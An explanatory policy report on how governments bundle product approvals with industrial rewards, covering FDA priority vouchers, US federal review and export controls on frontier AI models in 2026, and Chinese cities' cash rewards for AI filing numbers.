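# Deployment approvals as industrial rewards and their effect on safety scrutiny

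## What does it mean to use a permission as an industrial reward?

Many products need official approval before a company may sell them, and governments sometimes use that approval, or a faster route to it, to reward firms that serve an economic aim. In June 2025, for example, the FDA, the US agency that approves medicines, announced a voucher that would shorten its review of a new drug from about 10–12 months to 1–2 months. The vouchers would go to companies "aligned with U.S. national priorities", which included making more drugs in the United States.

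The location of a company's factory is little evidence of whether its drug is safe. The worry about using permissions as industrial rewards is that once a government has economic reasons to want a product on the market, the people who check it may do so less carefully. This worry is more pressing for AI because governments that want their own companies to lead in frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time) would also have to stop an unsafe one. Recent US decisions on such models raise this concern directly.

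### Permission, industrial policy and independent review

A deployment permission is any official act that lets a company sell or use a product. These acts include licences, safety certificates, mandatory pre-launch filings, export authorisations and exemptions from rules. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" about as broadly, to include permits, certificates, registrations and statutory exemptions. Exemptions count because releasing one firm from a rule can help it as much as granting it a licence.

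Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, define industrial policy as government policy that explicitly aims to change the structure of economic activity for a public goal, such as growth, exports, good jobs or the climate transition. Subsidies are the best-known tool. They also list import protection, public provision of land or training, and exemptions from specific regulations, and they treat officials' attention as a scarce good that a state can direct to some firms over others. An industrial reward is a benefit the state gives a firm for serving its economic or strategic aims. Bundling means tying a deployment permission, its speed or its terms to industrial support, or to a firm's commitments on matters such as investment and prices.

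Rewarding firms for building factories is not suspect in itself, and Juhász and colleagues think the theoretical case for industrial policy is strong. But industrial policy and safety regulation require opposite things of officials. Industrial policy relies on their discretion to promote one activity and not another, usually without announcing the latter choice, whereas safety regulation is supposed to treat like cases alike. *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018), the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide for nuclear regulators, recommends that they apply requirements consistently and predictably, in proportion to the radiation risk. By that standard, whether the applicant is a national champion should not affect the decision.

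It is therefore valuable to have independent safety review, done by people whose decisions, careers and budgets do not depend on the industrial outcome. The IAEA guide recommends that the regulator be separate from whoever promotes the technology, and that no department responsible for promotion set or approve the regulator's budget. It also emphasizes competence, which people tend to forget. A regulator needs enough expertise of its own to judge what applicants submit, or it ends up relying on the applicant's judgement, however well the law protects it.

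No regulator is wholly independent, since all of them work within a state's laws and budget. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on how governments design these agencies, therefore treat independence as a matter of degree. Formal protections such as fixed terms and limits on dismissal help, but they do not determine how an agency behaves. By independence Carrigan and Poole mean insulation from elected officials, whereas the IAEA guide is mostly concerned with distance from promoters. In a bundled approval the elected government is often the promoter, so the two kinds of independence tend to coincide.

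### Four forms of bundling

1. The permission is itself the prize. The state grants a licence, or waives a rule, in return for something it wants. In August 2025 the chip makers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences.
2. Speed or a lighter procedure is the prize. The FDA voucher is of this kind, although its future is in doubt: McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, relays a Reuters report that the agency has shelved the scheme, which the US health department disputes.
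3. Winning the permission triggers a subsidy. Some Chinese cities pay a cash award to a developer once its AI model completes the national filing that opens it to the public.
4. One official or body controls both the permission and the support, or the state owns a stake in the applicant. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, as the Cato Institute notes in a book review, had the task of both promoting and overseeing the country's nuclear power industry. On the ownership side, the French state owns EDF, whose reactors a French public authority licenses.

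A single scheme can combine several of these, and each creates pressure at a different point. If the permission is the prize, the official deciding whether to grant it has to weigh jobs or revenue against risk. If speed is the prize, the standard for approval can stay the same while the time for meeting it shrinks. A subsidy that follows approval may not change the reviewer's procedure, and the reviewer may never hear of it, but the applicant and the city paying it have more to lose from a refusal. Where one body holds both powers, the pressure can arise without anyone striking a deal.

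Juhász and colleagues distinguish conditions that a firm must meet before it gets support from conditions on what it does afterwards. A company that wins faster review by promising a domestic plant may get its approval years before anyone can see whether the plant has been built. If it never is, the government has two unattractive options. It can overlook the broken promise, or it can punish the firm through an approval that was supposed to rest on safety.

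### How to tell whether scrutiny has weakened

"Weaker scrutiny" is easy to allege, but the claim is useful only if it breaks down into things an outsider could, at least in principle, look up.

| Sign of weaker scrutiny | What to check |
|---|---|
| Less evidence demanded | Number and size of the tests required; requirements waived |
| Less time or expertise | Reviewer hours and specialists per application |
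| Less power to refuse | Who signs the decision; how often seniors overrule staff; past refusals and withdrawals |
| Less monitoring afterwards | Inspections, incident reports, follow-up studies completed |
| More harm | Accidents, injuries or recalls per unit of use |

Every row needs a comparison, either with similar products outside the scheme or with the same regulator before the scheme began. Choosing one is hard because governments do not give out rewards at random. In December 2025, for example, the FDA said it had awarded a voucher based on strong results from a late-stage trial. Drugs chosen that way should turn out better than average even if reviewers barely examine them, so a good record among rewarded products could hide a drop in scrutiny. The bias can also run the other way if a government favours struggling firms.

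The power to refuse is probably the hardest of the five to observe. A regulator that never refuses anything may lack the power to do so, or it may persuade weak applicants to withdraw early. The IAEA guide recommends that regulators document and publish their decisions with the legal and technical reasons, which would help. Juhász and colleagues describe a similar problem in industrial policy. They argue that a government need not pick winners reliably but must be able to let losers go, which is politically hard. The US government kept backing Solyndra, a solar manufacturer with a federal loan guarantee, long after it was clear that the company would not become viable. An administration that cannot stop backing a failing firm may also find it hard to refuse that firm an approval.

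#### Speed

An approval can be fast without being careless. Agencies usually report the length of a review as the time between the final application and the decision, and that interval can shrink without anyone doing less work. Under the voucher scheme, a company sends in its manufacturing data and draft labelling at least 60 days before the final application and can submit most of the rest before its clinical trial has finished, so some of the work happens before the reported review period begins. Bringing the experts together for a day, instead of passing the file from office to office, also saves time. The FDA kept the right to extend the review if the data were incomplete or the trial results ambiguous.

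A voucher for faster review does not always lead to unusually fast approval. Daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug with such a voucher, won approval on a timeline typical of breakthrough cancer therapies, according to the Reuters report that McGovern summarises.

None of this clears the scheme. In FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the agency commits itself to the same legal requirements for voucher drugs as for any others and leaves the decision with the centre that would normally make it. That is a description of the design by the body that runs it. A shorter calendar can also mean that reviewers ask fewer follow-up questions, or that they feel unable to ask for another month. Reviewer hours, requests for more data and the number of extensions would tell the two stories apart, and the number of months would not. (A slow review proves just as little,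 since a file can sit unread in a queue for most of a year.)

#### Clean records

When accidents are rare, their absence is weak evidence of good scrutiny. Suppose careful review approves only machines with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year, while careless review approves machines with a 1 in 1,000 chance. If fifty machines run for five years (250 machine-years), the chance of no serious accidents is 0.9999^250, or about 97.5%, for the safer design and 0.999^250, or about 78%, for the more dangerous one. Someone who started out thinking careful and careless review equally likely should, after five years without an accident, put the probability of careful review at only about 56%. It would take roughly 3,000 machine-years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident from the more dangerous design.

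A second problem is that the signs interfere with each other. A regulator that cuts its monitoring will record fewer incidents, so less scrutiny looks like better safety. Any claim that a bundled approval did no harm therefore depends on who counted the incidents.

### Dual mandates, political connections and capture

Three terms recur in the research on this subject, and they overlap with bundling without meaning the same thing.

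A dual mandate is a standing legal or practical duty on one body both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety, as in the Japanese nuclear case. Bundling can happen without one. The FDA, for example, describes its task as protecting public health, with no mention of helping drug makers, yet it ran a scheme that favoured domestic manufacturing. Carrigan and Poole caution against assuming that an agency with a dual mandate will fail. Combined missions can blur its goals and reduce staff motivation, but they can also let its divisions share information, and much depends on management and the mix of professions among the staff.

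A politically connected firm has ties to officials through its executives, owners, donations or lobbying, but studies differ on which ties count. *Politically Connected Firms* (Faccio, 2006) looked at 47 countries and counted a firm as connected if a large shareholder or top officer sat in parliament or government, or was close to a leading politician or party. It found that a firm's value rose significantly when the firm announced a new connection. Investors evidently expect connections to benefit firms, though a share price cannot show whether the benefit is a contract, a loan or more lenient inspections. SKEMA's *Corporate political connections*, a business school's summary of 176 empirical studies, uses a much broader definition, under which a firm is connected if its survival and success affect the interests of at least one powerful political actor. By that definition, an industrial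 reward can itself create a connection. Once a minister has opened a company's new plant and claimed credit for the jobs, the company's success matters to the minister, even if the company never donated to a campaign.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object to loose uses of the term, which people often apply to any regulatory failure. They ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, and to show that policy shifted away from that interest toward the industry's and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They admit that this strict test may miss real cases, but they think false alarms are currently more common. They also distinguish weak capture, in which industry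 influence makes regulation less valuable but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement.

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture fits bundled approvals awkwardly, because the push may come from the government, which wants the factory or the lower price, while the company merely accepts the offer. Scrutiny could then weaken badly without capture in their sense, because the industry did not cause the shift. So capture researchers, who naturally look for lobbying, may find none without having settled whether safety scrutiny weakened.

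### Evidence from outside AI

Most of the evidence that bears on AI comes from medicines, aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil, and driverless cars are the closest comparison. Official permission for AI models is only a few years old where it exists at all. Nobody yet has a long enough record of approvals, refusals and accidents for a proper comparison, and harms from a general-purpose model are harder to count than plane crashes.

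Findings about the reviewers themselves transfer best from other industries to AI. A civil servant whose minister badly wants an approval is in much the same position whether the file describes a reactor or a language model, and so is an agency whose budget passes through the ministry for industry. Effect sizes do not transfer. If a study finds that connected firms face a certain percentage fewer penalties, that figure applies only to the country and industry studied.

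The products also differ. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, while a developer can change a model from week to week. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft type, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work. Drug reviewers also have trial designs and measures of success that specialists have debated for decades, and AI testing has nothing as settled. Checks before launch therefore cover less of the risk for an AI model than for a drug, and monitoring after launch has to cover more.

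## How have US decisions on frontier AI models been tied to industrial aims?

At the start of 2026, a US company could release a new AI model without asking the federal government. By August, the White House had drawn up a review process for the most capable models, shown it to a small group of companies and declined to publish it. By then the administration had also forced one leading model off the market and delayed another. Officials cited security as the reason for the restrictions, and worries about competitiveness shortened the review. The Commerce Department, which imposed the harshest restriction, also promotes American technology abroad and owns shares in technology companies.

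### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model able to exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human guidance. Anthropic shared it with about 50 organisations so they could find and patch flaws in their own software, and planned to add 70 more. The White House opposed the expansion, citing national security but also doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. Its motives were therefore mixed from the beginning, because it was also concerned about its own supply as a customer.

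In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation to beat China.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. The law firm Taft attributes the postponement to concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). David Sacks, the administration's former "AI czar", had reportedly raised objections, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said that day that he did not want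 to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the US lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

Trump signed a reduced version in private on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30. The text of Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in this way:

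- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The decision rests on classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks or defend against them.
- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The clock stops at the release to partners, so the public launch can come later still.
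- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Clause 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. This withholds a new power but leaves existing ones alone, although people often read it as a ban on licensing. Section 5 expressly preserves whatever authority departments already have by law, and the difference between new and existing powers mattered within ten days.

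The order's stated aims include both security and "global AI dominance", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for Congress, describes the order's goals as dual. The briefing says the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. It also notes a shift in federal policy from AI safety (for instance, whether a model's values match human ones) towards security against attack. This shift limits what even a careful review under the order can find. The order does not call for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might act against its developer's wishes, and its section on frontier models does not provide for monitoring after release.

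### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations. Three days later it received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this was an "is-informed" letter, with which Commerce can tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

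Commerce relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown finds the letter unprecedented in several ways. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had told industry in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. It also applied a rule written for countries such as China and Russia to all foreigners. Congress was still considering a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought the department lacked it.

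According to press reports, officials acted after a US company told them that researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the finding was serious. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the demonstration it reviewed uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this position, but officials did not publish the letter or their evidence, so outsiders cannot weigh the two accounts. Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

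On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*. "Alignment" here could mean that Anthropic had repaired a safeguard or done nearly anything else the government wanted.

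The letter's legality remains in doubt. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the department's statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion had asked the court to undo.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone in late June, but the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to start with a small group that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The first group had 20 partners, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government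 was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).

OpenAI complied on 26 June but objected publicly. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes a blog post in which the company argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default and called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider availability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit inside the Commerce Department, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and the public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after OpenAI had complied.

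A White House official rejected that description in a statement added to Axios' report of the clearance (*Scoop*, 2026). The official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

### A framework the public cannot read

The voluntary framework Trump ordered in June was ready by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the final text with a larger group of companies, but they did not plan to release it. The benchmarks and the threshold for coverage must be classified. The framework itself is not classified, but an official said this did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" it.

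Outsiders' knowledge of Trump's AI framework comes from people who attended the briefings. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, though the last two terms aren't clearly defined. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Various administration officials conduct the review together, with no single agency responsible. Officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so reviewers see the product people will use, but at the point when the company has the most to lose from a delay.

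The framework's text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown about it, including which models it covers. Outsiders also cannot tell which later models were reviewed. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations first, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes an earlier delay to OpenAI's own decision to add safety tests, after judging that the model's hacking ability might reach the company's "critical" level. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2, to subscribers and developers on the same day, 17 November, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. That could mean that the government had finished its review beforehand, the model fell outside the framework, or OpenAI did not volunteer it.

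The administration also reduced what the public learns from testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. Meanwhile, the White House was gaining power to choose early users. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a CNBC report on a programme called Gold Eagle, a central body that would decide which partners get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

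Members of Congress have responded with bills and a letter to the administration. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight to a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that the work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

### Commerce as regulator, promoter and investor

Executive Order 14409 gives the Commerce Department a small role. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead, and they consult Commerce through its standards institute. In practice, however, Commerce wrote the June letter, tested GPT-5.6 and announced that Fable could return.

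The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing unit, also exists in large part to help American companies sell their products. It runs the government's export promotion service, and in July 2025 Trump told it to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI, from chips to finished applications. When Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, it gave the unit the extra task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. This arrangement would not meet the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard of keeping regulators separate from promoters, though that does not show that any particular test was lax.

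The Commerce Department has also taken stakes in chip and quantum-computing companies. The best known is a stake of about 10% in Intel, which the government acquired in August 2025 largely in exchange for grants it had already awarded. Press reports have also described talks about government equity in AI developers, including an idea from OpenAI that involved a 5% stake. These talks are easy to confuse with the government's completed deals.

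| Arrangement | Status | Known link to a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD pay 15% of some China chip revenue | Agreed, August 2025 | Yes, for chips: the payment was the price of export licences |
| Government stake in Intel | Agreed, August 2025 | None |
| Free licences and half-price usage of OpenAI's products for US governments | Agreed, September 2026 | None stated |
| Government equity in AI developers, including the 5% idea | Discussed | None known |

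OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* presents the company's discount as an extension of an offer from the year before, which predates any federal review of releases. The timing looks suspicious at first because OpenAI announced the discount a week after launching GPT-6 Astra, but software companies often offer governments low prices. Anthropic has also given California's agencies a 50% discount, and California does not decide when Anthropic may release a model.

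Government equity in a developer would be a more serious concern than a discount, because the government would have much more to lose from refusing approval. If it owned 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion, for example, a refusal that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion on paper. The officials facing that loss would work for the same administration as the reviewers.

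### Did industrial aims trim the review?

The president postponed an order on safety review, giving the US lead in AI as his reason, and then signed a version that cut the period from 90 days to 30. This reduction is the clearest evidence that US decisions on frontier AI models have been tied to industrial aims.

It is less clear how much the change reduced scrutiny. No federal review of this kind existed before, so even a 30-day review is an increase. A 90-day wait is also long when developers may replace a model within that time, and they will not join a voluntary scheme that asks too much of them. BGR grants that some people may disagree with the 30-day length, but it considers having a voluntary framework at all a "workable starting point". As with drug reviews, the length of the review matters less than having enough skilled staff, and the government has not disclosed how many people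 do the work. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, doubts that it has enough. PYMNTS reports that he called the system "almost vibes-based" and said the administration had not hired the experts the work needs.

The exemption for open models is a more ambiguous case. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia, whose chips run both open and closed models, sent staff to the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met both Lutnick and Trump the week before, according to the same article. The exemption also seems backwards for safety, because a check before release matters most for models that nobody can recall.

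Still, there are decent reasons unrelated to Nvidia for leaving open models out of the framework. The open models that worry Washington most come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them. It is also not obvious that open developers benefit from being left out. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have a government seal. Huang's meeting a week before the decision shows only that he had access.

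Other parts of the framework suggest that industry did not simply get what it wanted. During the 30 days, companies reportedly have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit employees' access. If that applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan reads it, a company that volunteers may lose the use of its best model for up to a month, which industry would probably not have included if it had written the rules itself.

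The June export controls are the strongest evidence that industrial aims alone do not drive US decisions on frontier models. Anthropic is one of the three companies with a clear lead in American AI, yet the government took its best model away from every customer three days after launch, over a flaw the company considered minor. An administration that cared only about beating China would not have done this. The German broadcaster DW called the order a potentially major setback for Anthropic's plan to go public.

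A less flattering explanation is that the government was punishing a company it disliked. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and the administration had failed to agree on military and intelligence uses of Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department was fighting in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, notes that the administration moved against Anthropic in that dispute the day before OpenAI signed a defence contract of its own. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the government also left a comparable product on sale.

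OpenAI's experience counts against favouritism as the explanation. If the government favoured any company's models, it favoured OpenAI's, yet two weeks later the White House held back GPT-5.6 as well. The public went without Fable for 19 days and waited 13 for GPT-5.6. Anthropic received a legal order after launch and OpenAI a request before it, but this difference in treatment is too small to be good evidence of favouritism. Two cases cannot settle much. It seems most likely to me that officials genuinely feared hacking and also had little patience with Anthropic.

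### Voluntary scheme or unofficial licensing

The administration says that companies choose whether to take part and that nobody needs approval. That is true of the June order, but from 12 to 30 June export law separately required Anthropic to have a licence before it could serve any foreign user.

The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls made it harder for other companies to refuse "voluntary" requests. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after a rival lost its newest models overnight. The think tank concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that the government can use this power without a published standard, stated reasons or a clear route of appeal. It suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while releasing one from a competitor his family had invested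 in, though it does not allege that this has happened.

Critics on the right have the opposite fear but have reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more burdensome than Biden's approach. Smaller developers worry about competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that large companies benefit because they know the rules and their challengers do not.

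A place on the list of trusted partners may be the most valuable favour the government can grant in its decisions on frontier models, although it goes mainly to the customers of AI companies. A bank or software company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can repair its systems first, and perhaps win business with it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership in September as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America, and said outsiders knew little about the programme. Early access for those who run hospitals and power grids makes sense for security. But the government could also use the list to reward political friends, and without published criteria the two uses would be hard to tell apart.

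There is no publicly known case in which the government set aside a tester's concern about a model in return for investment, a discount or shares. The closest documented case is the shortened window, where competitiveness shaped the rules for every company at once. That differs from a bargain over one model, though it may end up affecting more models. The lack of evidence for a bargain deserves only modest weight, because the documents that would show one are mostly not public: the June letter, the tests that preceded the release of GPT-5.6, the reasons for choosing each partner, and the framework itself.

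## How do China, South Korea and Utah connect AI approvals with industry support?

In China, a company needs a filing number from the state before it may offer a chatbot to the public, whereas federal review in the United States is officially voluntary. Several Chinese cities pay companies that obtain a filing number. South Korea has made one ministry responsible for both promoting and regulating AI. In Utah, a state office that relaxes rules for AI companies also aims to encourage their growth.

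### How a Chinese AI service gets its number

The legal basis for China's AI approvals is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to that public. Providers must assess the safety of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and file it with the authorities. In practice, this requirement applies to nearly all public chatbots. The aims stated in the first article are to help generative AI develop and to regulate its use, and the ministries that approved the text include those for industry and economic planning as well as the police.

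The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large Model Filing and Registration* takes companies through the process:

1. The company notifies the cyberspace office of its province and collects a form.
2. It assesses its own service and writes a safety report. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2025), has set requirements for the training data, the model and the surrounding safety measures since November 2025. The company also hands over its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
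3. It gives officials two kinds of test account, one with its additional content filter and one without, so they can see how the model behaves when the filter is off.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model falls short, the company changes it or the paperwork and applies again. If it passes, the office forwards the file to Beijing.
5. The national CAC reviews the documents again and makes its own technical evaluation. It then issues a number or makes the company start a new filing.
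6. The CAC publishes the service on a list, and the company must display the model's name and number in its product.

A company that only connects its app to a model with a number registers with the local office and does not have to submit a safety report.

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed China's national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total reached 796 by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). By 31 October it was 1,245, with another 955 apps on the local register, according to the *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC approved 48 services in January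 and February and 133 in September and October, nearly three times as many. Its announcement gives no figures for reviewers, test results or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the CAC hired more people or spent less time on each service.

### Registration or licence?

Scholars disagree about whether the Chinese procedure, *bei'an* ("putting something on file"), is a formality. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, presents two views. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observations that many companies now only register their safety assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators made the process closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

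The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filings between April and June 2024. Their accounts mostly support Sheehan. China runs two systems in parallel. The older one, for algorithms in general, is largely a formality, but the newer one, for public generative AI, can involve several rounds of testing and retraining before the CAC is satisfied. Scholars may disagree partly because they are looking at different systems. The Guangzhou guide also supports Sheehan, since a company must pass the central evaluation to get a number.

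For a public chatbot, the filing works as an unusual kind of licence. One lawyer pointed out that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, and some companies may keep doing so for a long time. The government publishes only the successes. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. This does not give a refusal rate, partly because academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have meant to release them.

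Everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected the review to put content control first, since China's rules require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values". A reviewer can strictly check a chatbot's political answers and still learn little about whether it could help someone write malware.

### Cash for a filing number

Official documents confirm that local governments pay for successful filings. The most plainly worded is the Chongqing Economy and Information Technology Commission's *Policies to Further Advance the "Starry Sky" Action Plan for Software and Information Services* (2025), which offers 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000, to companies "that obtain the central CAC's generative AI large-model filing for the first time". The commission issued the policy with the city's planning, finance, labour and big data departments, but not with its cyberspace office.

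Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, offers a similar reward, according to rules that the trade site Laoyaoba reprinted. Fuzhou's version also covers apps on the local register, according to the Fuzhou Evening News' *Nine Measures to Back the AI Industry* (2026).

Elsewhere, other subsidies depend on the number. The City of Zhuhai (2025) proposed in a draft to pay a larger share of the computing bills of companies that have one. The Xiamen Municipal Government Office's *Measures to Further Promote the AI Industry* (2025) subsidises local businesses that buy models on the national list. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *Guide to AI "Model Vouchers", First Half of 2026* also subsidises purchases of listed models, as does the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology for industrial projects.

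| Place | What a filing number brings | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Haizhu, Guangzhou | Up to 1 million yuan, once | Developer |
| Chongqing | 500,000 yuan, once | Developer |
| Fuzhou | Up to 200,000 yuan per model on the national list and 100,000 yuan per app on the local register, with a limit of 500,000 yuan a year | Developer |
| Zhuhai (draft) | Up to 60% of computing costs instead of 50%, with a limit of 10 million yuan a year | Developer |
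| Xiamen | Up to 30% of the price of a model, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year | Developer's customers |
| Beijing development area | Up to 50% of the price of a model, with a limit of 5 million yuan | Developer's customers |
| Beijing city | 15% of non-hardware receipts from a first industry project, with a limit of 30 million yuan | Company that delivers the project |

Not every city rewards filings. Quanzhou's 2026 package (Quanzhou Municipal Government Office, *Measures to Support the AI Industry*, 2025) subsidises computing, cloud services and training, but not filings. The prizes therefore look like a local choice rather than a national instruction.

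A city can reasonably make the filing a condition of its subsidies, since it might otherwise subsidise illegal services. A cash prize for passing is odder but also defensible, because compliance costs money and a small company might otherwise launch without filing. The lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026) write in *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?* that people often underestimate the question of whether a business that connects to an existing large model can simply launch. The law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026) reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, over six times the number of services and apps that had a number by October. If a prize brings some of those companies into the system, officials will examine more models.

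The prizes are too small to matter to a major developer, but they may matter to the makers of specialised models, who are now most of the applicants, at least in Guangdong. More than 90% of that province's filed models target a specific industry, according to the Nandu Big Data Research Institute's *Why Companies with Filed Models Put Down Roots in Guangdong* (2026). The vouchers probably have more effect than the cash prizes. In a city that pays half the price of a model only if the model has a filing number, a company without one will struggle to find local customers.

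### The local office and the central check

The provincial cyberspace offices that forward applications belong to governments that count filings as an economic achievement. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, told the municipal legislature in January 2026 that the city led the country in registered models (Xinhua, *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models*, 2026). In February, the city's internet office said one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

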